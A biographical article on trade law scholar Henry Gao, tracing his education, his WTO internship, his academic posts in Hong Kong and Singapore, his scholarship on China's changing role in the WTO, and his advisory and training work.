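# Henry Gao: the career of a Chinese trade law scholar at Singapore Management University

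## How did Henry Gao become a trade lawyer, and what posts has Gao held?

Henry Gao, in full Henry Shuchao Gao, is a Chinese legal scholar who works on the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and China's place in it. He is Professor of Law at Singapore Management University (SMU), which he joined in December 2007. He had earlier spent about a year at the WTO in Geneva, soon after China became a member, and then taught in Hong Kong. Most of the record of his career comes from CVs and profiles that Gao or his host institutions supplied. These documents agree on nearly all the dates but differ on a few ranks and titles.

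Member governments use the WTO to negotiate trade rules and settle disputes about them. Its permanent staff, the WTO Secretariat, serve the members and do not decide cases. A dispute goes first to a panel of experts who sit for that case only. Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a seven-member tribunal with its own secretariat, until it lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a WTO treaty especially relevant to Gao's early career, members open service sectors such as telecommunications to foreign suppliers.

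China joined the WTO in December 2001 and took on obligations that reached deep into its domestic law. Gao and Gregory Shaffer, an American trade law scholar and frequent co-author of his, write in *How China Took on the United States and Europe at the WTO* that the government "invested massively" in legal capacity. It did so at first to adjust to requirements that the United States had pressed on it, and in the process learned to defend its own interests through the WTO. This required Chinese lawyers who could work with the WTO agreements, and there cannot have been many in 2001, when Gao was finishing an American law degree.

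### Beijing, London and Nashville

Gao holds law degrees from three continents. The first was an LLB, the undergraduate law degree, which he earned with highest honours in 1998 at the China Youth Politics Institute in Beijing, also translated as China Youth University of Political Studies. As a student there, he won the grand prize of the Jianhao or "Genius Power" Scholarship, a national scholarship from the China Youth League and the All-China Students Federation. Singapore Management University's *Henry Gao*, the faculty profile with the fullest list of his degrees and posts, dates the prize to 1997. An older CV, the university's *Henry Shuchao Gao*, places it after graduation and calls it the highest honour for university students in China.

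Gao went to University College London on a second scholarship, the UCL/China Vinson Chu Scholarship, and finished a master's degree in law (LLM) in 1999. He also completed a certificate course for law teachers there, so he was probably already considering an academic career. That same year he gave a guest talk on legal reform in China at London's School of Oriental and African Studies.

He then moved to Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee, for a JD, the three-year American law degree. Vanderbilt gave him a Dean's Scholarship for all three years. He was president of the student International Law Society for two terms and also earned a certificate in law and business, which the law school runs with Vanderbilt's management school. When he graduated in 2002, he received the Raymonde I. Paul Scholarship in Transnational Law. According to the older CV, the only source for both claims,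 he was the first student from outside the United States to win it and had earlier been the first UCL/China Scholar.

None of Gao's three degree titles refers to trade, but his interest in it may go back to Beijing. In 2016 he published a short memoir called *20 years of teaching, studying, researching and practising WTO law*. Twenty years earlier, in 1996, he was an undergraduate and the WTO was about a year old. If the 20 is not just a round number, he began studying WTO law well before China became a member. His practical opening came at Vanderbilt, when he applied for an internship at the WTO as China was joining in 2001.

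### A year in Geneva

The WTO recruits only nationals of its members, so it had no Chinese staff before China's accession, and an earlier application would have been pointless. *Ex-intern of WTO, now professor, takes stock of China's evolving role* (Zhang, 2021), an interview for the newspaper China Daily, reported this rule and Gao's memories of arriving in 2002. "I was the first Chinese intern in the organization," Gao said, adding that colleagues were friendly and wanted to learn more about China from him. By this account, he spent the first three months responsible for setting up links between WTO headquarters and the Beijing WTO Center. In one conversation, Supachai Panitchpakdi, then the WTO's director-general, was keenly interested in how China saw its own accession. The university's list of posts is consistent with this account, showing Gao as a legal expert at the Beijing WTO Affairs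 Center from 2002.

According to that list, Gao held two positions in Geneva, as a legal intern at the Appellate Body Secretariat in 2002 and as a short-term consultant in the Trade in Services Division of the WTO Secretariat in 2003. He told China Daily that his whole stay lasted one year. That year presumably included both positions, since he was teaching in Hong Kong before the end of 2003.

The first of these offices, the Appellate Body Secretariat, does legal work for the appeal judges. Fudan Law School's *Fudan LL.M. Student in International Law Completes Internship with WTO* (2019) describes it as a group of lawyers and support staff who give legal and administrative help. In World Trade Institute's *MILE Alumni Profiles* (2017), Xiaolu Zhu, a lawyer there since 2006, lists the duties as researching legal issues, preparing analyses and opinions, and advising the Appellate Body's members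 and the more senior lawyers. An intern would have done the more junior work. According to the older SMU CV, Gao helped panels and the Appellate Body in "several high-profile cases", which it does not name. The Trade in Services Division deals with the GATS, and Gao continued to study services, first telecommunications and later digital trade.

Gao's profiles sum up the year in one claim, that he "started his career as the first Chinese lawyer at the WTO Secretariat". The wording is almost identical in WTO's *Henry Gao*, a page for the organisation's programme of university chairs, in ITIF's *Henry Gao*, from a Washington think tank on technology policy, and in The Conversation's *Henry Gao*. Such repetition usually means that one biography is being reused, so the three pages count as roughly one source. The claim is still plausible, because the WTO publishes it on its own site and there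 was little time for anyone to precede Gao. The nationality rule had kept every Chinese citizen out until December 2001, and he arrived the next year. But "lawyer" covers an internship and a temporary contract, not a permanent staff post, and only the temporary contract was strictly in the WTO Secretariat.

China Daily's version contains a more serious error. Zhang wrote that the successful application earned Gao "a place on the Appellate Body", which the article likened to a supreme court. Gao worked for the tribunal's support staff and never sat on the tribunal itself. Zhang Yuejiao was the first Chinese national to do so, according to CGTN's *Rewarding moments of WTO's first Chinese Appellate Body judge* (2020). The second was Zhao Hong, whose appointment Peking University Law School announced in *Law School Alumni Ms. Zhao Hong was Elected to the WTO Dispute* (2016). In May 2004, before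 the tribunal had a Chinese member, Gao wrote a magazine article in Hong Kong asking whether Chinese experts could become WTO "judges". Four years later, he, Zhang Yuejiao and a third contributor co-wrote a chapter on foreign trade in a guide to Chinese business law.

He also wrote about the internship in *The road less travelled* (2015). This essay and the 2016 memoir were published in Beijing, in collections edited by Yang Guohua and Shi Xiaoli. Yang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, later served as an arbitrator in the first WTO appeal arbitration after the Appellate Body stopped work, according to Tsinghua University School of Law's *THU Law Professor Yang Guohua Acted as Arbitrator of the First WTO* (2022). Fudan University in Shanghai sent its first intern to the Appellate Body Secretariat, where Gao had interned, in September 2018, after a Fudan delegation had visited and agreed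 terms for regular internships.

### Hong Kong and Singapore

After leaving Geneva, Gao became a lecturer at the School of Law of City University of Hong Kong in 2003. In the same period he taught short courses on WTO dispute settlement at Tongji University in Shanghai and at Nanjing University. In 2004 he returned as a visiting professor to the China Youth Politics Institute, where he had graduated six years earlier.

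In 2005 he moved across the city to the University of Hong Kong as an assistant professor. He also became deputy director of its East Asian International Economic Law and Policy Program, the centre of the university's work on the WTO. Hong Kong hosted the WTO's ministerial conference that December. Gao organised a conference in February on China's participation in the WTO (also the title of a book he co-edited that year) and another during the ministerial meeting on the legal side of the Doha Round of global trade negotiations. He also coordinated a WTO training course for officials from the region. He explained the WTO to general readers in Chinese as well as to lawyers in English, and between 12 and 22 December he wrote seven commentaries on the ministerial conference for the newspaper Ming Pao, on subjects ranging from European farm subsidies to whether the Korean farmers deserved support.

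Gao soon took up visiting posts. In 2006 he taught at Bond University in Australia and at a transnational law institute that Duke University ran with the University of Hong Kong. In 2007 he taught at the International Studies Centre of Canada's Queen's University. He has been a visiting professor at an academy of trade law in Macau since 2006 and on a master's programme in international economic law in Barcelona since 2008.

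At the end of 2007 Gao moved to Singapore, where SMU had just set up a law school. The university's documents differ on his rank in his first month. His faculty profile lists him as a tenure-track associate professor from December 2007. A seventeen-page SMU CV, also headed *Henry Gao*, lists him as "Lecturer of Law" for December 2007 only and as associate professor from January 2008, as does an earlier version of the CV. The older prose biography says he joined as an associate professor, which supports the faculty profile. The one-month lectureship looks more like a temporary label used until his real contract began than a job he was hired to do.

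Gao received tenure in January 2010, about two years after he arrived, and became Professor of Law in July 2022, having been an associate professor until then. He also holds a named fellowship at the university, with the title Lee Kong Chian Fellow. He has taught WTO law, Chinese law and torts (the law of civil wrongs) there, and later a course on legal issues in economic relations between the United States and China. Between 2008 and 2014 he led six small research projects with grants of roughly S$22,500 to S$40,000 each. The first was on the procedure by which Chinese companies can ask their government to investigate foreign trade barriers. In 2023 he and three other trade lawyers, Jennifer Hillman, Nicolas Lamp and Joost Pauwelyn, published an electronic casebook on international trade law.

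Two profiles list Gao as Dongfang Scholar Chair Professor at the Shanghai Institute of Foreign Trade, a post missing from Singapore Management University's lists. One is The Conversation's profile, which dates from his years as an associate professor. The other is *Henry Gao*, published by the Hinrich Foundation, an Asian trade policy charity on whose advisory board he sits. A later copy of the foundation's profile lists only his Singapore post. Neither organisation gives dates for the Shanghai chair, but he most likely held it alongside his job in Singapore and it has since lapsed.

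Two research affiliations are better documented. Gao is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and a fellow of CIBEL, a centre for Chinese business and economic law at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. He has written with CIBEL co-director Weihuan Zhou on the US-China trade war and Chinese state capitalism.

### Learned societies, editorial boards and the leave of 2026

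The first professional bodies Gao joined were mostly Asian or tied to China. He joined the board of the China Law Society's WTO association in 2005 and the Asian WTO Research Network in 2006. In 2006 he also joined the trade law committee of the International Law Association. According to his older CV, he was the committee's only member from the People's Republic of China.

Gao's more recent positions are at the centre of the field in the United States and Europe. He sits on the Executive Council of the American Society of International Law for 2024 to 2027. UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Chander Elected to American Society of International Law Executive Council* describes the council as the society's board of directors and says members serve three years, which matches the dates in Gao's CV. In 2025 he joined the board of editors of the society's journal. American Journal of International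 Law's *Editorial Board* lists him among the editors, which confirms the post independently of Gao and his employer. He was on the editorial board of the Journal of International Economic Law, a leading journal in his specialism, from 2021 to 2025, then moved to its advisory board. He has helped edit the Journal of Financial Regulation since 2013.

Gao's current status at SMU is unclear. In June 2026 his university faculty profile listed him as both "(On Leave)" and "Full-time Faculty". A month later the law school's page still listed him as full-time faculty, with no mention of leave, and in August the WTO's page still gave Singapore as his affiliation. The university has not given a reason for the leave, its length or where he will spend it, and no announcement of a post elsewhere has been found. It may be an ordinary sabbatical.

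## What did Gao argue about China in the WTO?

Gao has written about China and the WTO since 2003. As China's conduct changed, he described it first as a new member that avoided lawsuits, then as an experienced litigant, and later as a member losing faith in the organisation. He has repeatedly argued that China takes the rules seriously when others apply them evenly, but becomes less willing to comply under pressure that looks discriminatory.

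In a 2003 journal article, Gao examined the legal issues raised by the Closer Economic Partnership Arrangement, which mainland China and Hong Kong had just concluded. Although Hong Kong is part of China, it is a WTO member in its own right, so WTO rules govern trade between the two. If the mainland admits Hong Kong goods duty-free, it must do the same for every other member unless the two have a regional trade agreement, a treaty in which two or more economies go beyond their obligations to all WTO members. In a Chinese-language chapter published in 2004, Gao discussed a wider agreement that would also include Taiwan and Macau.

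Gao also criticized Beijing in two 2005 commentaries for a Hong Kong newspaper, both listed in his older CV from Singapore Management University. In one, he warned that China's zero tariff on Taiwanese fruit might violate WTO rules. In the other, he called a textiles agreement between China and the European Union illegal and lacking in vision.

That year Gao and the trade lawyer Donald Lewis also published *China's Participation in the WTO*, a 486-page collection. Shi Guangsheng, the trade minister when China joined, wrote the general introduction. In *China's Changing Perspective on the WTO* (2022), Gao summarised Shi's argument that membership served China's growth, its opening to trade and investment, and its market reforms.

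### Aggressive legalism and the semiconductor case

Gao's own chapter in the book was *Aggressive Legalism* (2005). The phrase describes a government that answers WTO complaints with legal argument and sues when other members' measures hurt its exporters, instead of treating each complaint as a diplomatic embarrassment and negotiating it away. Scholars had applied the phrase to Japan, which began to meet American trade pressure with litigation in the 1990s, and South Korea had made a similar turn. Gao probably had these two countries mainly in mind as East Asian examples. Neither had a reputation for going to court, so they were a more useful guide for Beijing than the United States.

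Gao argued that China should stop automatically settling WTO disputes. He had worked towards this view in a series of columns on WTO disputes for a Beijing trade magazine in 2004. In May he wrote about a case then under way, which China Daily's *Agreement ends first complaint at WTO* (2004) described as the first WTO complaint against China. His September column covered the practice of East Asian countries and what China could learn from it.

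The case concerned China's 17 percent value-added tax on semiconductors. China gave refunds for chips made in China and for some designed there but manufactured abroad. On 18 March 2004 the United States requested consultations, the compulsory first step in a WTO dispute. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) argued in *U.S. Files WTO Case Against China Over Discriminatory Taxes* (2004) that the refunds broke the rule of national treatment, under which a member may not tax imported goods more heavily than similar domestic ones. According to USTR, American exporters sold $2.02 billion of semiconductors to China in 2003.

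The two governments settled in under four months, and no panel ruled on the dispute. USINFO's *U.S., China Settle Dispute over Semiconductor Tax Refunds* (2004) reported that China agreed to immediately stop certifying new products and manufacturers for refunds and to end the refunds on Chinese-made chips by April 2005. In October 2005 both sides told the WTO that China had carried out the agreement.

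In *Taming the Dragon* (2007), Gao described this as part of a pattern. He argued that China's senior leaders attached "disproportionate importance" to WTO cases and preferred to stay out of them. In the first four cases in which other members sued China or threatened to, it kept a low profile and settled. As complaints multiplied, the threat of being sued became less effective, and China began to fight cases on legal grounds. Gao warned that an over-aggressive strategy could drag everyone into trade wars.

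The semiconductor case supports only part of this argument. It fits the habit of settling, but China may have given up little by conceding, because a refund reserved for domestic goods is hard to defend under national treatment. A trade war did follow the warning, in 2018, but it began with tariffs that the United States imposed outside the WTO procedure.

### From rule taker to rule maker

The terms on which China joined the WTO help explain its later cases. Gao (2007), in *China's Participation in the WTO*, an article that shares its main title with the book, called some of these terms "WTO-minus" because they left China with fewer rights than other members. One concerned anti-dumping duties, which a country may charge on imports sold below their normal value. For 15 years, other members could treat China as a "non-market economy" and disregard its domestic prices when calculating that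 value, which made high duties easier to justify. China also conceded far more on tariffs than comparable countries. Shaffer and Gao put its average tariff ceiling at 10 percent, compared with 31.4 percent for Brazil and 49 percent for India.

In his best-known account of what China did next, the 2011 chapter *China's ascent in global trade governance*, Gao argued that China had moved from a "taker" of existing rules to a country that would "shake" them in its own interest or even "make" new ones. His short essay *China on the world stage* (2010) had already given dates and cases for this argument.

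In this account, China was a rule taker until February 2006. It settled quickly even where it "might have some good arguments". It learned by watching other members' disputes, and from August 2003 to 2006 it joined almost every new panel as a third party, a member that may make submissions without being on either side. From March 2006 it was a rule shaker. It contested complaints about car parts, intellectual property, and publications and films, going as far as the Appellate Body if necessary.

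The third stage, rule maker, began in September 2008. By then, China had felt the effect of its entry terms. Gao reasoned that China could not realistically leave the WTO and rejoin, and was unlikely to get the consensus needed for an amendment, so litigation was its remaining option. Four of the five cases China had filed since then challenged American or European duties and safeguards on Chinese goods. Gao read the cases as attempts to change the rules, above all the entry terms. He expected some success because panels and the Appellate Body had not been fond of such duties and safeguards and might read ambiguous terms narrowly.

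They did so in part. In 2011 the Appellate Body restricted combining anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on the same Chinese goods, a ruling the United States later listed among the tribunal's errors. But China lost the case over its export restrictions on raw materials, again because of its entry terms. "Rule maker" overstates this record, since any litigant that wins a contested interpretation shapes the rules a little, and China was mostly trying to escape terms that applied to it alone.

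Gao argued that China stayed quiet in the Doha Round of trade negotiations because of its mixed position. It called itself a developing country, and developing countries wanted rich ones to stop subsidising farm exports. But China bought large amounts of wheat, cotton and soybeans, so it benefited from cheaper subsidised crops. Saying so was "politically awkward", and silence was safer. In *From the periphery to the centre*, Gao (2012) found that China played only a supporting role even after it entered the small group of members at the centre of the talks. He went further in a 2015 chapter, *From the Doha Round to the China Round*, writing that China "doesn't really challenge the status quo".

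China's drive for regional trade agreements began with the Southeast Asian countries in 2002 and had brought in nine partners by 2010. China made nearly all of them recognise it as a market economy, which weakened the anti-dumping rule from outside the WTO. Gao expected the drive to slow, partly because the rule would lapse in 2016 and China would no longer need the recognition. He underestimated the resistance to this in Washington and Brussels.

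Other scholars adopted the scheme. *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, a 2023 chapter, cites Gao among others for the three stages and calls the change "widely observed", though it starts the last stage in 2010. In his slides, *China and WTO*, Gao applies the labels separately to disputes, negotiations and regional agreements. He dates China's rule-making in regional agreements from 2015, but in the closing recap he puts a question mark after "maker" for these agreements and for negotiations, though not for disputes.

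### How China learned to litigate

In *China's rise* (2018), Gao and Gregory Shaffer examined how a country with few trade lawyers managed to move through these three stages. The 70-page article draws on more than a decade of fieldwork in China, Washington, Brussels and Geneva. The WTO interested them partly because, they wrote, it was the only forum in which China had resolved its disputes through law and third-party decisions.

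Their answer was the government's investment in legal capacity, which included training, a small litigation staff and the best outside lawyers. The commerce ministry set up a division for WTO cases in 2001 and a second in 2009, as complaints increased, and its specialist staff grew from five to nine. China hired leading American and European law firms for its disputes, and in 27 of its first 28 cases as a defendant it paired the foreign firm with a Chinese one. An American lawyer on China's side compared this arrangement to "technology transfer". In the later chapter version of the study, Shaffer and Gao add that the ministry has a reason to press for compliance at home, because it both defends China's laws and challenges those of other countries.

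Jacques deLisle, a scholar of Chinese law and politics at the University of Pennsylvania, thought this picture too hopeful. His published response to the article, *China's Rise, the U.S., and the WTO* (deLisle, 2018), praised the fieldwork but questioned the weight the article put on Chinese lawyers who favoured the WTO. He wrote that these lawyers may overrate their own influence, that some law firms took trade cases to win government favour, and that some officials saw WTO law only as current policy. China's formal obedience to rulings might also amount to what another study had called "paper compliance". His main argument was that top leaders set the direction, and that Xi Jinping's government was growing more nationalist and more suspicious of Western ideas.

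In a second response, *Comment on Shaffer and Gao*, Robert Howse of New York University questioned what the tally of Chinese victories proved and how far good advocacy decides WTO cases. He also found China's arguments weak in two important cases it lost, on raw materials and rare earths, where it had to justify its restrictions on policy grounds.

Gao's list of journal articles contains no reply to either critic, but the later chapter partly concedes deLisle's criticism. It acknowledges that many in the United States and Europe see newer Chinese policies as breaking WTO rules in letter or spirit, and it questions whether the academic exchanges will survive Xi's nationalism and the trade war. The complaint about informants matters more for the claim that WTO law changed how Chinese officials think than for the staffing figures and the pairing of law firms, which do not depend on anyone's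 opinion of their own importance.

### From A-plus student to alienated member

By 2022 Gao's account had become more pessimistic. *China's Changing Perspective on the WTO* divided China's view of the organization into three stages, aspiration, assimilation and alienation, and this time he wrote from China's perspective. In 1971 two Chinese ministries had dismissed the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, as "a tool for the imperialists", but by 1986 China was applying to resume its place in it. China kept negotiating after the Western boycott of 1989 and NATO's bombing of its embassy in Yugoslavia in 1999. Gao thinks either event could end such talks today.

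Gao argues that a period of assimilation followed China's entry into the WTO. In February 2002 President Jiang Zemin told provincial governors and ministers that WTO rules could help "govern the government". Gao compares China in these years to a keen student sitting an exam, and reports that two senior WTO figures gave China an A-plus, in 2002 and 2011.

Relations worsened in stages. China came through the 2008 financial crisis well, and its leaders began to doubt that they needed more market reform. Then China lost the raw materials case because its entry terms did not expressly mention the general exceptions in WTO law, which let members restrict trade for purposes such as conservation. It had expected to rely on those exceptions. One of its former trade officials complained that China had been made a "second-class citizen".

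The dispute over market economy status did more damage. Under China's entry terms, the special anti-dumping provision was to expire after 15 years, in December 2016. Beijing took this as a promise of equal treatment. The European Union and the United States refused to recognise China as a market economy, and China sued both. According to a leaked draft, the panel in the European case sided with the EU. China suspended that case in 2019 and let it lapse a year later. By then the United States had put extra tariffs on most Chinese goods and was blocking appointments to the Appellate Body.

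In response, Gao argues, China defended the WTO in speeches but began to copy the practices it condemned. In his view, China's retaliatory tariffs broke WTO rules, as the American tariffs had. When China signed a deal in 2020 to buy fixed quantities of American goods, it became, in his words, "an accomplice in the crime". It also restricted trade with Australia and Canada after political quarrels. When it lost a case over American safeguards on solar panels, it kept the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals.

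Gao attributes the change to the United States, which he says "effectively taught China" that it could ignore the rules. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the change itself. Much of it comes from speeches by Chinese leaders and ambassadors, who had an incentive to blame Washington. Gao himself dates Beijing's doubts about market reform to the financial crisis, years before the tariffs. The American example probably made rule-breaking easier to justify, but deLisle's point about China's leadership explains at least as much of the change.

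### Is Gao too kind to China?

Gao's tone varies with the audience. In the China Daily interview of December 2021, for the twentieth anniversary of China's entry, Zhang quoted him as saying that China had done "notably well in fulfilling its WTO commitment". He said China had promised to cut its car tariff to 25 percent and had lowered it to about 15. He also praised China for shortening its list of sectors closed to foreign investors and becoming more transparent.

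The car tariff is a fair example, but the remark on transparency is harder to reconcile with what he published a few months later. WTO members must notify the organization of their subsidies. Gao wrote in 2022 that China's first notification came nearly five years late and left out local government subsidies, which China took another ten years to report. In 2011 the United States had identified more than 200 Chinese subsidy measures that China had not declared. Gao also did not endorse Beijing's claim of full compliance, saying only that people might debate it. A state-owned newspaper may have left out his reservations, or he may not have voiced them.

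Gao often criticizes the West more sharply than China. The title of his 2018 commentary for the website East Asia Forum, "Broken promises set a bad example for China in the WTO", refers to American and European promises about market economy status. Gao quoted the piece in 2022 and wrote that events had largely confirmed its prediction that China would follow the West from words to actions. He asked Western governments to drop their "double standards", beginning with the non-market method in anti-dumping cases. That demand rests on a reading of China's entry terms that the leaked panel draft rejected, though the panel never issued a final ruling. It is easier to accept his tactical advice that new rules should be worded neutrally and that negotiators should offer China something in return, even a token.

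State-owned enterprises are the hardest test of this approach because Western governments regard them as a main source of unfair competition. One long-running dispute is over whether such a firm counts as a "public body", which would make cheap steel or credit from it a government subsidy. Gao and Weihuan Zhou published a book about these firms, *Between Market Economy and State Capitalism*, in 2022. In a 2019 article with Bai Xue, they wrote about building a market economy in China through "WTO-inspired reform" of state firms. This is close to what Jiang hoped for in 2002, and it depends on China's leaders still wanting such reform.

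### The "reciprocal" tariffs of 2025

Gao has recently returned to writing about the United States. In April 2025 the US government announced "reciprocal" tariffs, with different rates for different trading partners. WTO members must treat one another equally and keep their tariffs within agreed ceilings. Gao had already argued that the 2018 US tariffs on China broke both rules, and the new tariffs raised the same legal problem but applied to most of the world.

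Gao's current CV from Singapore Management University lists two articles on the subject from that year. He and Zhou asked in the World Trade Review whether, and when, trade wars can be good. He also wrote *From Great "Liberator" to "Landlord Seeking Rent"* alone for the American Journal of International Law, on what the tariffs mean for Asia and beyond. The title echoes Ng Eng Hen, then Singapore's defence minister, who used the landlord image in February 2025 to describe how Asia's view of the United States had changed. Applied to trade, the image suggests a country that charges others for market access they had held as a right under WTO rules.

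## Whom has Gao advised and trained?

Gao's profiles describe him as an adviser to "many national governments" and many international bodies. His WTO profile names the WTO, the United Nations, the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the European Union and several others. Most of the roles with known dates are teaching posts or seats on advisory boards, and only a few are consultancies. In Singapore Management University's dated list of his posts, Vietnam's government is the only one that appears as a client for advice. The other governments in his profiles mostly hired him to teach.

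### Teaching trade officials

Gao began lecturing in 2004 on the Regional Trade Policy Course for Asia-Pacific, which the WTO ran with the University of Hong Kong for officials from about 30 countries. He was its academic coordinator in 2005 and 2006, while he taught at the university. According to the WTO's profile, he played an "instrumental role" in setting up the course. According to the Hinrich Foundation's profile, he coordinated the first such course in the region with official WTO sponsorship. That does not quite fit the university's dates, which have him lecturing on the course a year before he coordinated it. Either someone else ran the first round or he did the work before he had the title.

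A course of this kind lasted about three months. The officials worked through the WTO agreements, from tariffs and anti-dumping duties to services, farm trade and intellectual property, and practised negotiating and arguing disputes. Their governments were bound by several hundred pages of treaty text and long schedules of their own commitments. Someone in each trade ministry had to know which domestic laws to change, what to report to the WTO, and when to complain about another member's measure. Small Asian and Pacific members had few people to do this work, and some had no permanent office in Geneva. In 2005 they also had to follow the Doha Round negotiations.

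China needed the same training on a much larger scale. In September 2005 its Ministry of Commerce held a national seminar in Shenzhen on the problems China would face as the transition periods in its entry terms ran out. Gao gave two lectures to senior provincial trade officials. One was on subsidies and the countervailing duties that other members may charge on subsidised goods, and the other was on China's promise to apply its trade laws uniformly across the country. Both subjects mattered to the provinces because a province that gave local firms illegal tax breaks, or ignored a national trade regulation, could put the whole country in breach. Even so, China's first subsidy notification, in 2006, left out subsidies from local governments.

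Two months before Shenzhen, Gao spoke in Taipei to Taiwan's Bureau of Foreign Trade about WTO dispute settlement and China's trade law. Taiwan is a separate WTO member and could face China in a dispute, so he had taught officials from two potential opponents in one summer. He spent much of the rest of that year teaching people outside government. He designed and co-taught a three-month course on WTO law for the Hong Kong Bar Association and lectured managers at China's Minsheng Bank on what China had promised foreign banks. In October he briefed Hong Kong journalists before the ministerial conference.

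After moving to Singapore, Gao taught on an executive programme at the Temasek Foundation Centre for Trade & Negotiations from 2008, and on an Asian Development Bank course on trade and investment integration from 2009. The WTO's profile of him also lists courses for the governments of Canada and Australia, but gives no dates or subjects. Since 2014 he has helped oversee the John H. Jackson Moot Court Competition, in which student teams argue a fictional WTO case.

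### How China built its own experts

Gao later wrote about the effort he had taken part in. He and Gregory Shaffer wrote *From Paternalism to Partnership*, on the growth of WTO legal expertise in China, for a book on the Chinese legal profession edited by David Wilkins and Sida Liu. They presented it at conferences in Seattle and Shanghai in 2015. The title suggests that the government first handled trade law on everyone's behalf and later worked with companies and their lawyers.

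The effort had mixed political motives. In their chapter on China's WTO disputes, Shaffer and Gao write that Western countries hoped membership would draw China into a liberal, capitalist world economy. Many Chinese leaders also wanted to use membership for domestic reform, but on their own terms, and they faced considerable opposition. Trained officials were useful for both purposes, because an official who knows why a subsidy is illegal can either remove it or defend it.

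Officials, law firms and scholars built expertise at the same time. Officials learned from seminars like the one in Shenzhen and from local offices such as the Beijing WTO Affairs Center. Law firms learned by working with the foreign firms that the government hired for its cases. Scholars moved between the two groups, and Gao, who went from an internship in Geneva to teaching the ministry's officials, is a fair example.

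In most WTO disputes, the government brings the case but an industry has the evidence and the money at stake, so the two have to cooperate. Gao received a university grant to study this relationship and later published an article on it, *Public-private partnership: The Chinese dilemma* (2014). Even after a company asks for an investigation of a foreign trade barrier, the state still decides whether to sue.

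In 2019 Gao and Shaffer drew lessons from China's experience for a Geneva collection on building legal capacity. Few countries could copy much of what China did, because China has faced dozens of WTO cases, enough to keep a specialist staff busy and give several law firms regular practice. A small country that has a WTO case once in ten years would train people who then left for other work. For such countries a shared regional course is probably the better investment.

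Gao had lectured for the ministry whose lawyers he and Shaffer later studied, which must have helped with access. It may also have made him more inclined to see the training as a success. Jacques deLisle's doubts about relying on pro-WTO lawyers apply here too.

### Work for APEC, Vietnam and the World Bank

Gao's best-documented consultancy was for Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. In 2006 and 2007 he was rapporteur, responsible for writing up the experts' discussions, for a project on the spread of regional trade agreements and whether they were creating a "new international architecture" for trade and investment. The project held a workshop in Hawaii in October 2006 and a conference in Bangkok that November, and APEC published the report in 2007. Gao wrote the opening synthesis and a chapter on China's strategy for regional trade agreements.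 He used the China chapter in his academic work, presenting it in Australia and Seoul and reprinting it in a 2008 book.

Far less is known about Gao's work for Vietnam. The university lists him as an expert adviser to the Vietnamese government in 2007 and 2008, but gives no ministry, subject or report. Vietnam joined the WTO in January 2007 and, like China, had to accept treatment as a non-market economy in anti-dumping cases for some years. Gao had just published on China's entry terms, so the government may have asked him about Vietnam's, though he may equally have worked on something else.

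Gao was a consultant for the World Bank from April to December 2007 and again from February to June 2009. His current CV at Singapore Management University lists two reports. The first, from 2007, covered China's export interests in services in Australia. The two countries were then negotiating a free trade agreement, and negotiators need to know which of their own industries could use a foreign market if it opened.

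The second report, undated in the CV, covers China's strategies in regional trade agreements for negotiating on competition, the environment and "mode 4", trade lawyers' term for people who travel abroad temporarily to supply a service. It almost certainly belongs to the 2009 contract. In May of that year Gao gave a paper at a workshop in Beijing on China's experience with labour, environment and competition clauses, and the report covers the last two. The report's main title, *Supporting China's regional trade agenda*, suggests that the World Bank commissioned it to help Chinese negotiators. The CV marks both reports as published but links to neither, and there is no sign of what the Chinese government did with them.

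### Judging complaints about public contracts

Gao's most judge-like outside role came in 2007, when the Hong Kong government appointed him to its Review Body on Bid Challenges, which hears companies' complaints about public contracts.

The body exists because of the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, an optional agreement whose parties open some of their public contracts to one another's suppliers. Hong Kong is a party, and mainland China applied to join in December 2007, so Beijing had a practical interest in Hong Kong's experience.

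Ordinary WTO disputes are between governments, and a company with a grievance has to persuade its own government to sue. Under the procurement agreement, a supplier can complain by itself, inside the country that awarded the contract. The version in force in 2007 set out the procedure:

1. The supplier first raises the matter with the agency that ran the tender, which must consider it fairly and promptly.
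2. If that fails, the supplier can bring a formal challenge. The government may set a deadline, but must allow at least ten days from when the supplier knew, or should have known, the grounds for complaint.
3. A court or an independent review body with no interest in the result hears the case. Unless a court can review its decisions, such a body must hear both sides, allow witnesses and give written reasons.
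4. While the case runs, the procedure must allow rapid interim measures, which can include suspending the purchase. The authorities may refuse if the public interest would suffer too much.
5. A supplier that wins gets either a correction of the breach or compensation. The government may limit compensation to the cost of preparing the bid or of the complaint.

The last step is the weak one because a correction is hard to arrange once the agency has signed with a competitor and work has begun, and a refund of bidding costs does little to make up for losing a large contract. A company that hopes to sell to the same government again may decide not to complain.

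Gao's main work on the subject is *The bid challenge procedures under the WTO government procurement agreement*, a 44-page article subtitled "a critical study of the Hong Kong experience" and published in the Public Procurement Law Review in 2007. He had presented it in Taipei and Beijing in 2006, so he was probably criticising the system before he was appointed to it, and the research may well have led to the appointment. In 2011 he contributed a chapter on the design and operation of Hong Kong's bid challenge mechanism to a book on the procurement agreement edited by Sue Arrowsmith and Robert Anderson. In 2021 he contributed a chapter on Singapore's emergency purchasing during the Covid-19 pandemic to another of Arrowsmith's collections.

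None of Gao's CVs names a case that he heard, and it is doubtful that he still sits on the review body. The public service section of his current CV omits it. The university's list of posts gives his term as 2007 to the "present", but it also lists him as a current member of the E15 Initiative, a project of a Geneva think tank that closed in 2018, so "present" may only mean that nobody has entered an end date.

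### Boards and think tanks

Since 2009 Gao has sat on the advisory board of the WTO Chairs Programme, which the WTO Secretariat set up that year to support university professors, mainly in developing countries, who teach trade policy, do research and advise their governments. The programme has the same purpose as the 2005 regional course but works over a longer period, because universities can keep training officials after visiting experts leave. The WTO lists Gao on its website, so the evidence for this role does not come only from him or his employer.

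Since 2014, Gao has also been adviser on trade negotiations to the Asia-Pacific Research and Training Network on Trade (ARTNeT), which the UN's regional commission in Bangkok runs. He had already spoken at the network's fifth-anniversary conference in 2009 about a small trade agreement among Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. In his paper, he asked whether the agreement was a "high standard or missed opportunity".

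Gao joined the Hinrich Foundation's advisory board in 2019, and the foundation's page confirms his membership. Advisory board members usually comment on plans and lend their names. No particular decision at any of the three organisations can be traced to him.

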